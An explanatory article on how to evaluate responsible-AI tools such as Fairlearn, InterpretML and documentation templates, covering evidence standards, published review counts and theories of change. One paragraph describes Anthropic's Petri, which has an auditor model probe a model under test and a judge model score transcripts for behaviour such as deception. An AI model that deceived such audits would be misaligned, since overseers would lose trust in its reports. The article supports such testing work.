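# How to evaluate tools that help practitioners build responsible AI systems

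## Why tools for AI developers are harder to evaluate than software for end users

A responsible-AI tool is software, a template, a guide or a process intended to help practitioners find, judge or reduce ethical and safety problems in AI systems. Practitioners are people who build, test or manage these systems as a job. The tool should mostly benefit affected people, such as the loan applicants, patients or job seekers on whom the finished system acts. They usually never see the tool or learn that anyone used it.

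These tools take many forms. Fairlearn is a fairness toolkit, a free Python library that grew out of Microsoft Research. A data scientist can use it to measure how differently a model treats groups such as men and women, and then adjust or retrain the model to narrow the difference. *InterpretML* introduces a Python package for interpretability, the attempt to explain why a model gives the outputs it does. The package offers models simple enough for a person to read, and methods for explaining models that are not. The European Commission supplies a documentation template, the Model Documentation Form, on which companies that provide general-purpose AI models record information that the EU's AI Act requires. A workshop guide can be as simple as a card game, such as Microsoft's Judgment Call, in which members of a product team write imaginary reviews of their product as people it might affect.

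Petri is a model-auditing tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. An "auditor" model then acts it out with the model under test, simulating users and tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs.

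Fairlearn, InterpretML and Petri are also toolkits, so their users make other things with them, such as models, tests or applications.

The Commission calls its form "user-friendly", and it may well be for the company employees who fill it in. But ease of use doesn't show whether anyone outside the company is better off, which is what an evaluator of these tools most needs to find out.

### One toolkit, from the data scientist to the loan applicant

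*Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020) works through a lending case for Microsoft and the consultancy EY. A lender wants to predict each applicant's probability of default, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on payments in the coming year. It automatically rejects anyone above a threshold. The dataset holds over 300,000 applications, 8% of which ended in default, and the model does not use the applicant's sex.

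After training the model, the data scientist gives Fairlearn the model's decisions on the 30% of applications that she kept out of the training data, along with each applicant's sex. Fairlearn calculates two error rates for each sex. The false positive rate is the share of people who would have repaid but whom the model rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of eventual defaulters whom it approves. The larger of the two gaps between men's and women's rates is the equalized odds difference, a standard measure of unfairness. Here it was 8 percentage points.

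She now has a choice of repairs. One algorithm sets a separate rejection threshold for each sex and reduces the difference to 1 point. But the lender would have to consider the applicant's sex when deciding, which is illegal under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Another algorithm retrains the model repeatedly, weighting past applications differently each time, and gives the data scientist a range of models to choose from. The best of these also reaches 1 point, at almost no extra cost to the lender, and does not require the applicant's sex to make a decision. However, Dudík and colleagues warn that lawyers still debate whether the training may use applicants' sex.

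| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay, but whom the model rejects | 27% | 32% |
| Men who would repay, but whom the model rejects | 35% | 33% |
| Women who would default, but whom the model approves | 37% | 32% |
| Men who would default, but whom the model approves | 31% | 33% |
| Equalized odds difference | 8 points | 1 point |

Before the retrained model can affect an applicant, model validators and independent auditors challenge the data scientist's assessment, and management has to approve the model. Any of them may prefer another model from the range, or the old one. If the retrained model goes live, an applicant it rejects receives a list of standard reasons, but nobody tells her that a toolkit played a part. She can apply again or hope for a manual review, which is rare.

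The table also shows that a tool can score well without clearly benefiting the people affected. The disparity almost vanished, but the model now rejects 32% of women who would have repaid their loans, up from 27%. For both sexes combined, the rate rose from 30% to 32%. However, fewer women receive loans on which they will default, and default can lead to debt collection and bankruptcy. Whether applicants gain overall depends on how much worse it is to default than to go without a loan. Dudík and colleagues treated gaps in the two error rates as equally bad, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The evaluation used past applications, so it cannot show how a lender's use of Fairlearn affected anyone.

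### What the user of a banking app can report

A customer who opens her banking app to pay the rent presses a few buttons and sees her balance go down. If the payment fails, she finds out within a minute or so, and she can ring the bank, leave a bad review or move her account. A researcher can learn most of what he needs to evaluate the app by watching her. Greenberg and Buxton (2008), in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, say such tests measure whether people complete their activities without disruptive errors and in reasonable time, and whether they are reasonably happy with the process and outcome.

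When someone answers a questionnaire about an app for end users, they are the person who benefits from the app. A data scientist who reports that Fairlearn was quick and pleasant to use is describing her own experience, not the effect on loan applicants. An applicant can't report that effect either, partly because he has never heard of Fairlearn, but also because the kind of unfairness it measures is a difference between rates across thousands of decisions, and he sees only one. He may be wrong about whether that decision was just.

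The benefit also comes late and depends on other people's decisions. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, describe a practitioner who finds a fairness toolkit straightforward in a test session but cannot get her team to act on its results at work. An evaluator who watched only her sessions with the tool might see no difference between the two settings. Even when the team does act, a lender needs up to a year to see which borrowers default, and some consequences take longer to appear. According to Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a tutorial built on the same lending case, people who are wrongly refused a loan may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. The lender will probably have replaced the model before an evaluator could measure these effects.

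Toolkits are also harder to evaluate because their users decide what to make with them. The banking app's designers know that customers will pay bills and check balances, and they can test those tasks. Ledo, Houben and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research*, describe toolkits as sets of building blocks that users reuse, combine and adapt, so any test covers a small part of what people might make. Two data scientists can both use Fairlearn correctly on the same loan model and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different definitions of fairness. Users may also change the tool itself. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners who audit AI systems and found that they often adapted existing tools or built new ones from scratch. Anthropic released Petri expecting users to refine its measures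 or build their own, so an evaluator who tests it with the original measures may learn little about the version that a particular team runs.

A responsible-AI tool may have to make its users stop and think, which would usually be a flaw in a banking app. Many of the tools that Berman and colleagues reviewed are meant to make practitioners reflect on their usual way of working and to disrupt it. Their makers also promise that the tools will fit into existing workflows with little or no new code, which conflicts with that aim. One evaluation in the review compared an automated tool with an interactive one and concluded that automation saved time but might reduce users' understanding, because they explored less. Fairlearn's developers accept that using it properly may sometimes lead to a recommendation not to deploy a system at all. A session that ended this way could score badly on a questionnaire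 about speed and satisfaction.

Last, these tools often succeed by preventing something from happening. Missed payments reveal that a lender wrongly approved a loan, but a wrongly rejected loan leaves no repayment record to reveal the mistake. A toolkit that prevents wrongful rejections therefore prevents errors that the lender could not have counted. The effect is even harder to measure when a company never launches a harmful system, because there are no applicants to study. The evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the tool, a question hardly anyone would ask about the rent payment.

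The difference between tools for AI developers and software for end users is one of degree. A banking app may also include features that are hard to evaluate, such as a savings planner whose benefit takes years to appear or fraud checks that succeed when no theft occurs. Some responsible-AI tools, meanwhile, help their users directly. The *InterpretML* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists debugging among the package's uses, and a data scientist who finds out why her model made a mistake can say so the same day. An evaluator can take her word for that benefit, but needs other evidence for claims about the people the model affects.

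### How human-computer interaction met the problem first

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) met part of this difficulty well before fairness toolkits existed, when they tried to evaluate toolkits for building user interfaces. In 2007 Dan Olsen warned of a "usability trap". Usability experiments rely on assumptions that don't hold for complex systems, yet researchers feel they must run one, however flawed, to get published. Ledo and colleagues list three such assumptions: people can use the system without training, there is a standard task to give them, and the problem is small enough to test. None of these holds for Fairlearn. Using it takes some statistical training. There is no standard task, because a large part of the work is deciding what "fair" should mean for a given loan. And the full job involves several departments, as the lending case shows.

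Greenberg and Buxton put the objection more bluntly a year after Olsen. They wrote that the market is full of unsold products that are "highly usable, but totally useless". Early airline reservation sites, by contrast, were very hard to use, but people used them heavily because they were worth the trouble. Usability methods are good at finding a tool's problems but reveal little about its benefits.

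Greenberg and Buxton's complaint about scientific standards may matter more for responsible AI. Researchers tend, often without noticing, to set up a situation that favours their own technique and then show that it wins. The result is an existence proof, which shows only that the technique works in at least one case. Greenberg and Buxton consider this weak evidence because they would expect any inventor to find at least one such case, and they want researchers to try hard to refute the claim. Fairlearn's lending case is an existence proof. Microsoft started the toolkit, and a team from Microsoft and EY chose the data, the definition of fairness and the model to report.

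But Greenberg and Buxton also argued that testing a good idea before it has had time to develop can kill it. Berman and colleagues concede this risk for responsible-AI tools, but reply that solid evidence would make it easier to persuade companies to adopt them. The worry seems reasonable for a prototype, but it is much weaker once a lender relies on a tool to assure managers or regulators that a model treats people fairly, because a useless tool can then do harm by falsely reassuring them.

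In 2018, Ledo and colleagues examined 68 papers on HCI toolkits and sorted the evaluations into four strategies. The most common was demonstration, in which the makers show what someone could build with the toolkit. It appeared in 66 of the papers and was the only evidence in 19. A demonstration shows that the toolkit's parts work together, but it doesn't show whether anyone except the makers can use them.

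Thirty-five papers include usage studies, in which outside participants use the toolkit. These studies can show which users can complete which tasks and where they get stuck. But researchers often recruit students in place of professional developers, and they may pick tasks that suit the toolkit. Even participants who take a toolkit home for a week often have documentation, equipment and direct access to its creators, which is more help than most real users get.

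Eighteen papers used technical evaluation, which measures the software's speed, accuracy and memory use. These measurements help compare a toolkit with older systems but are of little use for judging what it is like to work with, since a program can be short and still be hard to write. In a heuristic evaluation, researchers check the toolkit against principles drawn from earlier successful designs. This method takes few resources and needs no participants, but no paper in the sample relied on it alone.

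All four types of evaluation can be applied fairly easily to Fairlearn. The lending case is a demonstration. Watching data scientists work with the library would be a usage study, checking that its algorithms shrink the gap across many datasets would be a technical evaluation, and an expert could review its design against principles. But none of the four measures what happens to the people affected by the systems that practitioners build. That is reasonable for a toolkit for building touch-screen interfaces, which exists mainly to help developers succeed. Ledo and colleagues hold that an evaluation must follow from the claims a toolkit's makers make, so a tool whose makers claim to reduce harm needs evidence about harm.

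### The basic terms, applied to Fairlearn

Usability is how easily the intended users can operate the tool. For Fairlearn, an evaluator would check whether a data scientist who writes Python every day can load her model's predictions, choose a measure of fairness and read the result correctly. A tool must be usable because it helps nobody if practitioners quickly give up on it.

Efficacy is whether the tool produces the desired result under ideal, controlled conditions. For example, a tool has efficacy if the gap between men and women shrinks when trained people use it with clean data, enough time and the authority to change the model. The lending case offers some evidence that the gap can shrink under these conditions.

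A tool is effective if using it causes the desired result in a given real setting. For example, Fairlearn is effective at a particular lender, with its staff and rules, if fewer applicants are unfairly rejected because the data scientists use it. Few published evaluations test this. Testing it also requires a written account of the desired result and the steps by which the tool should produce it, which evaluators call a theory of change. Usability researchers use "effective" more narrowly, to mean that people can complete their tasks with a system, so a paper may report that a tool is effective without having examined whether it produces the desired result in a real setting.

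A study that tests a tool's usability well may still be poor evidence of its effectiveness. Berman and colleagues imagine a study in which participants follow a tutorial and use a software toolkit to explore a dataset. If the computer and data resemble those at work, the session is a fair guide to whether people will be able to use the toolkit there. But it is weak evidence of the toolkit's effectiveness, because it leaves out everyone the participants would have to negotiate with at work.

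A confounder is something other than the tool that could explain the result. Suppose lenders that use Fairlearn have smaller gaps between men and women than lenders that do not. A head of risk who cares about fairness may have introduced Fairlearn and, in the same month, ordered staff to review borderline rejections by hand. The reviews alone could explain the smaller gaps. Company size is another likely confounder, since small firms may have nobody whose job includes fairness.

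Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that the tool caused the result. Randomly assigning teams to use Fairlearn would raise it, because which teams got the toolkit wouldn't depend on how much their managers care about fairness. It falls if a team in the comparison group borrows the toolkit from colleagues, or if the teams that struggle most leave the study early.

External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people, organisations and tasks. The lending case comes from one dataset with a default rate of 8%. A newer study of fairness methods in credit scoring, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), used 20,000 applications from a digital lender in Southern Europe where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. A repair that cost the first lender almost nothing might cost the second more. Results also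 go out of date. The 2020 lending case presents an interactive dashboard as a main part of Fairlearn, but according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the project no longer develops it, and a version is now in a separate Microsoft package. A practitioner who installs Fairlearn today would learn very little from a usability study of that dashboard.

Studies with high internal validity often have low external validity. In a two-hour experiment, an evaluator can randomly choose who gets Fairlearn and keep everything else the same, but the participants have no manager to persuade or launch date to meet. In a year-long study inside a lender's credit department, participants have both, but staff also change teams, new regulations take effect, and a new version of Fairlearn comes out halfway through. Any of these changes could account for the result.

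## What published evaluations have measured, and how to read one

Most published evaluations of responsible-AI tools test whether practitioners can use the tool, and very few test whether using it changes anything. Berman and colleagues give the most detailed account of these evaluations. They searched the literature in late 2022, listed 243 tools, picked 27 for variety, and read 37 publications to see how people had evaluated those 27. Some publications used several methods, and a few only described the tool.

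| Method | Publications | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 | A group works through the tool together |
| Worked example | 7 | The writers apply the tool to a sample problem |
| Follow-up survey | 7 | Participants answer questions after a workshop or trial |
| Illustrative case study | 4 | The writers describe a case of the tool in use |
| Think-aloud session | 3 | A participant uses the tool and says what she is thinking |
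| Survey alone | 3 | People answer questions without a trial beforehand |
| Personal experience | 3 | The makers report on using their own tool |
| Contextual inquiry | 2 | A researcher watches someone work and asks questions along the way |
| Focus group | 2 | A group discusses the tool |
| Interviews | 2 | A researcher questions people one at a time |

The table lists thirteen of the publications only under worked example, case study or personal experience, none of which requires outside participants. It has no row for controlled experiments.

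Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly, and only two of those studied it. One tested Value Cards, teaching materials on fairness in machine learning, in a classroom. The other tested the Model Card Authoring Toolkit, which helps community members compare models and choose one, in a series of pilot workshops. Both teams looked for "initial effectiveness" and wrote that effectiveness in practice still needed measuring. The third publication, on the card game Judgment Call, asserts that the game's effect on society comes from how well it helps people explore ethical questions. The fourth, on a toolkit for community groups that want to challenge a government's use of AI, warns that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes such a project succeed.

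Berman and colleagues did not draw a random sample, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also read only work in English, could not see what companies test in private, and finished their search almost three years before Anthropic released Petri.

### Four habits that limit the conclusions

Published evaluations most commonly measure only usability. In one study of fairness tools, researchers timed how long people spent on each part of the software. Participants spent the longest on a diagram of causes and effects, averaging about six and a half minutes of a 20-minute session. This shows what held their attention, but not whether they noticed the unfairness in the model. An evaluation of the fairness toolkit Aequitas warns that ease of use can even do harm, because it may lead people to trust a tool too much.

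Makers also tend to judge a tool by how well it fits into the way practitioners already work. The team behind Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which looks for bias in models, wanted users to be able to try it without reading the documentation. When makers test a tool against a requirement like this, one meant to disrupt usual practice can pass without disrupting it. "Datasheets for Datasets", which proposes a list of questions for people who publish data, accepts that companies will have to change their workflows and incentives to make real use of the list.

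At least nine of the publications describe some part of their evaluation as "realistic" or "real world", usually without specifying whose circumstances they mean. In a study of InterpretML, the realistic setting was a programming notebook with US census data from 1994. Other evaluators used old German credit records or COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Several evaluators recruited only within the large technology company they worked for, and several relied on computer science students. Many recruited through their own contacts, who probably care more about responsible AI than the average practitioner does, so the tool may look better than it is. Only one publication reports participants' demographic background.

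Finally, most evaluators study people alone. In the Aequitas study, each participant played the decision-maker for a team and reviewed a notebook of analysis by an imaginary teammate. Participants could not ask the teammate questions, and no manager could overrule them. Working alone may also make a tool look worse. In a study of Interactive Model Cards, which let people explore a model's documentation, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what the model did from the tool alone. At work, a colleague might have quickly explained it to them.

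### Wider counts of the same literature

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) did a broader review in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They started from 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools. The makers of 82 of those tools (36.3%) gave some evidence of having checked usability or effectiveness.

This standard was very easy to meet. Pilot programmes and experiments counted, but so did hypothetical case studies, such as a description of staff at an invented hospital using the tool. The share of tools with evidence that they work must therefore be smaller than 36.3%, though this count doesn't show how much smaller. In one respect the count may understate the evidence, because Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at what the makers had done before publication. It would leave out later tests by other researchers, such as those of Fairlearn.

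*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that involved people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, three used contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Many of the studies don't evaluate a tool but examine how a company handles fairness or who writes its documentation. The review also excludes experiments without industry practitioners, so the wider literature may include more than two experiments on tools. But its count shows how rarely researchers watch practitioners at work or compare groups of them. Interviews can show why a team abandoned a toolkit, but they are a poor way to learn whether it improved the team's model, since the person answering may never have checked.

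The same pattern appears within a single type of tool, dataset documentation, which records where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) found 59 publications on such tools, of which 51 proposed a tool or framework and only eight studied one in use. The tools' makers mostly promised transparency and accountability, but they disagreed about how documentation would achieve these. Some expected that answering the questions would make a dataset's creators reflect. Others wanted to help the dataset's users scrutinise it, or to repair poorly kept records. Most gave little evidence that their tool had these effects, although a few studied whether theirs prompted reflection. Thirty of the 51 proposals do not mention involving the people concerned in the design, and only two describe both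 asking for those people's views and using them in the design.

None of these reviews shows that the tools fail. A datasheet may well stop someone from training a medical model on unsuitable data, but hardly anyone has checked whether datasheets have this effect.

### Why so few studies test effectiveness

Researchers can publish a new tool based on its design, often with a small usability study. Following several companies for a year takes much longer and may yield one paper with an unclear result. Berman and colleagues note that individual researchers may lack both the skills and the incentive to do this.

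Getting access to practitioners is also hard. Academics contributed to 46 of the 59 publications on dataset documentation, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that companies preparing to launch a product have little time to explain their work to outsiders. Researchers employed by a technology company can easily recruit their colleagues, but then they learn about only one company.

Money is short, and the team that built the tool often has to pay for the evaluation from the same budget. An experiment also assumes that everyone in the treatment group gets the same thing, but toolkits such as Fairlearn keep changing, and participants may change how they build AI.

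Makers who evaluate their own tools also have a conflict of interest. Companies made 15 of the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues studied, and several publications describe cycles in which the makers build, test and revise their own tool. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it leaves room for the bias towards one's own technique that Greenberg and Buxton described, and the makers' reputations or their employer's sales may depend on the result. A company can also choose not to publish a disappointing result. The reviewers infer these causes from the papers and from their own experience of building tools, and they did not measure how much each one matters.

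Holding off on trials is sometimes defensible. Greenberg and Buxton warn against testing too early, and a year-long trial would make little sense for a workshop guide that its makers plan to rewrite next month. Requiring trials would also favour large companies, which can afford them.

However, an untested tool can waste a team's time. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite an estimate that a team needs between six and 24 hours to create a template for FactSheets, a form for documenting AI models and services. If the form does no good, the team could have spent that time testing its model. Kuehnert and colleagues add that practitioners may misuse an unvalidated tool. Makers also don't reliably return to test their early designs. Thirty-one of the 51 documentation proposals appeared between 2022 and 2024, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues now want researchers to pause the design of new ones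 and study why companies don't adopt those that exist. It is reasonable to require more evidence when the claims for a tool are stronger or when it requires more time and trust from practitioners. For example, a few observed discussions are enough to support a claim that a game produces good discussion.

### Six questions to ask, and one evaluation to try them on

A reader can judge most evaluations by asking what the makers claim, what they compared the tool with, who took part, what they measured, who ran the study and what they left out. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case because its evaluation is more careful than most. Its two lead authors led the count of 226 tools, so they knew the field's weaknesses.

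Kim and colleagues' tool is a process that outside experts use to examine an AI system and how an organisation built it. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. They tried it on two systems, one that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts.

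Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, usable in different organisations, and effective at finding problems specific to a system. Each of these claims needs different evidence. They rightly define effectiveness in causal terms, which is a high standard for a study of two systems to meet.

The two trials and the interviews don't show that the process caused the discoveries, because they include no examination of the same systems without it. Kim and colleagues grant that an improvised audit might find similar problems, though they expect a standard process to make results easier to compare across systems. Having experienced researchers sit down with the staff and ask questions may have been enough to reveal the problems.

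The process is meant for professionals in assurance, auditing or governance, but the research team applied it in both trials. The team wrote the interview questions and knew what each one was supposed to bring out, which someone working only from the document would not. Interviews with six outside experts who had worked in the field help to fill this gap, but they captured how usable and effective the process seemed to the experts, which Kim and colleagues describe as a shallower view than the trials gave. The trials also covered only two systems, though these differed in useful ways.

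Finding a problem is an intermediate outcome that matters only if the problem is real and somebody fixes it. A count of problems found doesn't show how many were missed, because nobody has a full list of a working system's faults. Kim and colleagues assume that a well-run development process leads to a better system. They call this assumption widely accepted and acknowledge that proving it would take long studies in many fields. Most of the promised benefit to families applying for housing assistance depends on that assumption being true.

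The tool's makers ran the evaluation. Kim and colleagues want third parties to assess AI systems because insiders have conflicts of interest, and the same reasoning applies to their own evaluation. The findings may still be correct, but the conflict is a reason to look closely at decisions the makers could have biased unintentionally, such as which systems to try and what to count as a problem. An evaluation is more convincing if the makers settled these decisions in writing beforehand or had someone else do the scoring.

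Readers should check whether a paper reports participants who dropped out, trials that went badly, and the hours the tool took. If it mentions none of these, they can ask the authors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the largest gap in their evidence when they say that only large, long-term studies could establish the practical value of the process. They also say that future versions must be more flexible and account for the timing of the assessment.

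The study therefore gives good reason to test the process with independent assessors. It would not justify the housing agency telling applicants that its system is fair. This process would count as validated under the standard that Kuehnert and colleagues used in 2025, and so would a tool whose makers had only imagined the two trials.

### Reporting standards, and a model from education

These questions are useful only if the answers are in the paper. Berman and colleagues want evaluators to report how they recruited participants, who those people were, what training they received, and what else could explain the result. A company considering the tool could then tell whether the study's setting resembled its own. Berman and colleagues also point to preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they can't quietly replace a failed prediction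 with one that fits the results.

Berman and colleagues look to education for a public body that applies such standards. The US Department of Education's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which has reviewed studies of teaching methods and programmes since 2003. It gathers other people's studies and checks them against published standards, but does not run trials in schools or endorse products. A handbook sets out the rules, and the Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) lists the kinds of outcome that reviewers may consider. Teachers can read reviews of single studies, summaries of the best research on a programme, and guides with practical recommendations. A head teacher deciding whether to buy a reading course doesn't have to assess the quality of the publisher's study herself.

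The clearinghouse is still operating, but its parent, the Institute of Education Sciences, has been cut heavily. The Trump administration cancelled many of the institute's contracts in February 2025, and Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes 'Sledgehammer' to Education Department Contracts* (2025) cited sources who said the clearinghouse was affected. According to *Institute of Education Sciences*, published by Congress's audit office, the GAO, on 1 December 2026, the institute lost 170 of its 192 staff and 108 contracts. It has since hired at least nine people, most of them staff it had laid off, and still has no strategic plan. Even so, the institute's *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) announced in February that the clearinghouse had completed 271 reviews since October.

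The model also has critics. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website on policy research, credits the clearinghouse with raising standards but argues that its reviews sometimes make ineffective programmes look effective. A strategy report on the website of the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) criticises the institute for tending to put technical precision ahead of relevance and timeliness. Rigorous evidence also may not change what schools do. When the institute was under threat in early 2025, a society of education researchers asked members for examples of federally funded research that had made a real difference to schools. Tyler and Drew, in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs*, write that there were hardly any.

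AI tools would be harder to review than education programs. Many education studies can use the same tests, whereas responsible AI researchers have not agreed on what to measure, or even on what a suitable control group would be. Governments have overseen schools for generations but have only begun to oversee AI developers. Reviews of software also go out of date faster than reviews of reading courses. However, messy conditions inside companies do not justify skipping trials, since education researchers run them even though pupils change classes mid-study and teachers go on strike.

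The greater obstacle is a shortage of studies for a clearinghouse to review. The American one reviewed 271 studies in about four months, more than three times the number of tools for which Kuehnert and colleagues found any validation. An easier first step would be for conferences to ask anyone who presents a new tool to state who tested it, on whom, and against what. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already requires data and model documentation with submissions and could ask for this too.

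## Stating what the tool is supposed to change, and choosing what to measure

An evaluator needs to decide what it means for Fairlearn to "work" before she can design a study. It could mean that the library calculates error rates correctly, that data scientists find it usable, or that a lender using it unfairly rejects fewer applicants. She then needs to write a theory of change before collecting any data. Berman and colleagues recommend writing it as a sequence of causal statements and, ideally, testing each one. She records any statement she can't test as an assumption, so that a company considering the tool can judge whether the assumption would hold there.

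### Writing a theory of change

Evaluators first need to state the tool's goal specifically enough that somebody could tell whether the tool had reached it. Berman and colleagues give the example of a standard protocol for documenting datasets, which might be meant to improve how datasets are curated or to reduce their misuse. An evaluator would study curation by observing the datasets' creators at work, but to study misuse they would have to find out what other people do with the data months later. A goal of "transparency" is too vague to guide either study.

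Suppose the goal is to reduce misuse of a dataset. The theory then has three steps: the dataset's creators record the right facts, later users read them before choosing the dataset, and people therefore train models on it only for purposes it suits.

| Step | Measure | Likely confounder | Evidence against the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators record the right facts | Share of the dataset's serious limitations that the document mentions, as scored by an outsider | Creators' expertise or life experience, which may lead them to notice limitations with or without the protocol | Documents written with the protocol omit as many limitations as those written without it |
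| Later users read them | Share of users who open the document before training a model and can name its main warning | A manager who makes staff read all documentation | Most users open the document after training, or never |
| People use the dataset only where it fits | Share of projects using the dataset that independent reviewers judge suitable | A better dataset appears, and users switch for that reason | Users who read the warnings misuse the dataset as often as those who did not |

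Berman and colleagues supply the steps and the concerns about expertise and alternative datasets. The other entries are illustrations.

Filling in the last row exposes a gap in the theory, because people can read a warning and ignore it. A data scientist may learn that all the scans in a dataset come from one hospital and use them anyway because she has a deadline and no other scans. The theory therefore needs another step, in which the reader is free to reject the dataset. Filling in a table like this takes an afternoon and can reveal a weakness that researchers would otherwise find only through an expensive, year-long study.

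*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, but most of its advice also suits responsible-AI tools. It recommends going further by writing down the direction and size of each expected effect, the ways the intervention could plausibly fail, and the signs of each failure. People might not adopt the intervention, it might not suit the task, or people might pass on its errors or make less effort because they have it. A creator who completes the documentation form and then stops examining the data would be an example of reduced effort.

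According to the guidelines, researchers who skip this preparation can't explain a good result or interpret a null one. If misuse stays the same after a company adopts the protocol, an evaluator who measured only misuse would have to guess whether creators left out the warnings or users never opened the document. Measuring every step would let the evaluator see which happened. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research, but this part takes little effort.

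### What toolkits assume about who does the work

Toolmakers often don't state their theory of change. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) tried to infer it from the documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Fairlearn. They chose these for variety from 57 they had found in 2021. Technology companies had made 16 of them.

Most of the toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individual data scientists or engineers, including some whose own documentation describes fairness as both a social and a technical problem. Many also recommend involving a wide range of people, including those whom the system might harm, but offer little guidance on how to find these people or what to do with their answers. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit, for example, recommends seeking information from people who may experience harm, but its list of ideal collaborators for the main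 exercise includes only disciplines involved in building the technology.

Wong and colleagues found that toolkits differ in how they are supposed to bring about change. Some rely on a practitioner reflecting on her work and then changing it. Deon, a program that generates ethics checklists, is aimed at developers who "have influence over how data science gets done", though many developers have little. Others rely on a team talking and reaching agreement, which does not help someone whose colleagues disagree with her or who feels pressure to keep quiet. A few rely on outside pressure, such as the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors.

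Almost none of the toolkits deal with power inside companies. Many encourage staff to raise concerns, but only one, Design Ethically, offers resources to help workers organise so that managers have to listen. Wong and colleagues want toolkits to support the non-technical parts of the work, to help users engage people without technical backgrounds, and to treat ethics as a matter for collective action.

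They studied documents and did not watch anyone use the toolkits, so practitioners may be filling some of these gaps themselves. Little is known about the effect of a toolkit's form, either. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, noted that nobody had explored whether it matters if a toolkit is, for example, a deck of cards or a website. Still, the review identifies a step that an evaluator should add to almost any theory of change, in which the person who finds a problem is able to get it fixed.

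### An invented example: 100 teams and a fairness toolkit

Suppose a company offers a fairness toolkit to 100 product teams and follows them for a year. Sixty teams try it, and 30 of them run it with a metric that suits their product. Twenty of those 30 have a real disparity between groups. Fourteen of these teams see the disparity in their results, seven change their product, and five of the changes are still in place at the end of the year. No other team fixes a disparity.

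Without the toolkit, three of the 100 teams would still have fixed a disparity, perhaps because a customer complained, so the toolkit's effect is two extra teams in 100. The evaluator can't observe what the 100 teams would have done without the toolkit, because they all had it that year. She has to estimate how many would have fixed a disparity from similar teams that did not get the toolkit.

| Step | Teams | Share of the previous step | Lasting fixes if no team dropped out here | Toolkit's effect in that case |
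|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the offer | 100 | | | |
| Try the toolkit | 60 | 60% | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Use a suitable metric | 30 | 50% | 10 | 7 |
| Have a real disparity | 20 | 67% | | |
| See the disparity | 14 | 70% | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Act on it | 7 | 50% | 10 | 7 |
| Keep the fix | 5 | 71% | 7 | 4 |

The last two columns assume that the shares at all other steps stay the same. They are blank in the row for having a real disparity because a team without one has not failed at anything. The company could still raise that share by offering the toolkit first to teams whose products make decisions about people.

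Choosing a metric and acting on what it shows are the steps that limit the result most, because half the teams drop out at each. If every team that tried the toolkit chose a suitable metric, ten fixes would last instead of five. Three teams would have managed a lasting fix without the toolkit, so its effect would more than triple, from two teams to seven. A clearer chart that let every team see its disparity would add only about two lasting fixes. The toolkit's makers could help teams choose a metric by writing better guidance, but getting teams to act is largely up to their managers.

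The makers could also use the same data to report, truthfully, that 70% of teams with a disparity found it, if they counted only teams that had chosen a suitable metric. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that makes this kind of selection harder. It requires a claim to specify the population, what the researchers assigned to people, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the size and uncertainty of the effect. For this toolkit, the claim would be: "Among product teams at this company, offering the toolkit raised the share that made a lasting fix from 3% to 5% over a year, compared with not offering it." The claim would also need a margin of error, which would be wide because reliably detecting such a small difference takes well over a thousand teams in each group.

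In practice, improving one step usually changes the shares at later steps. Teams that need persuading to try a toolkit may be less willing to act on its results, or a later step may have a fixed capacity. If the company's lawyers can approve only seven model changes a year, helping more teams see their disparities would not lead to more changes.

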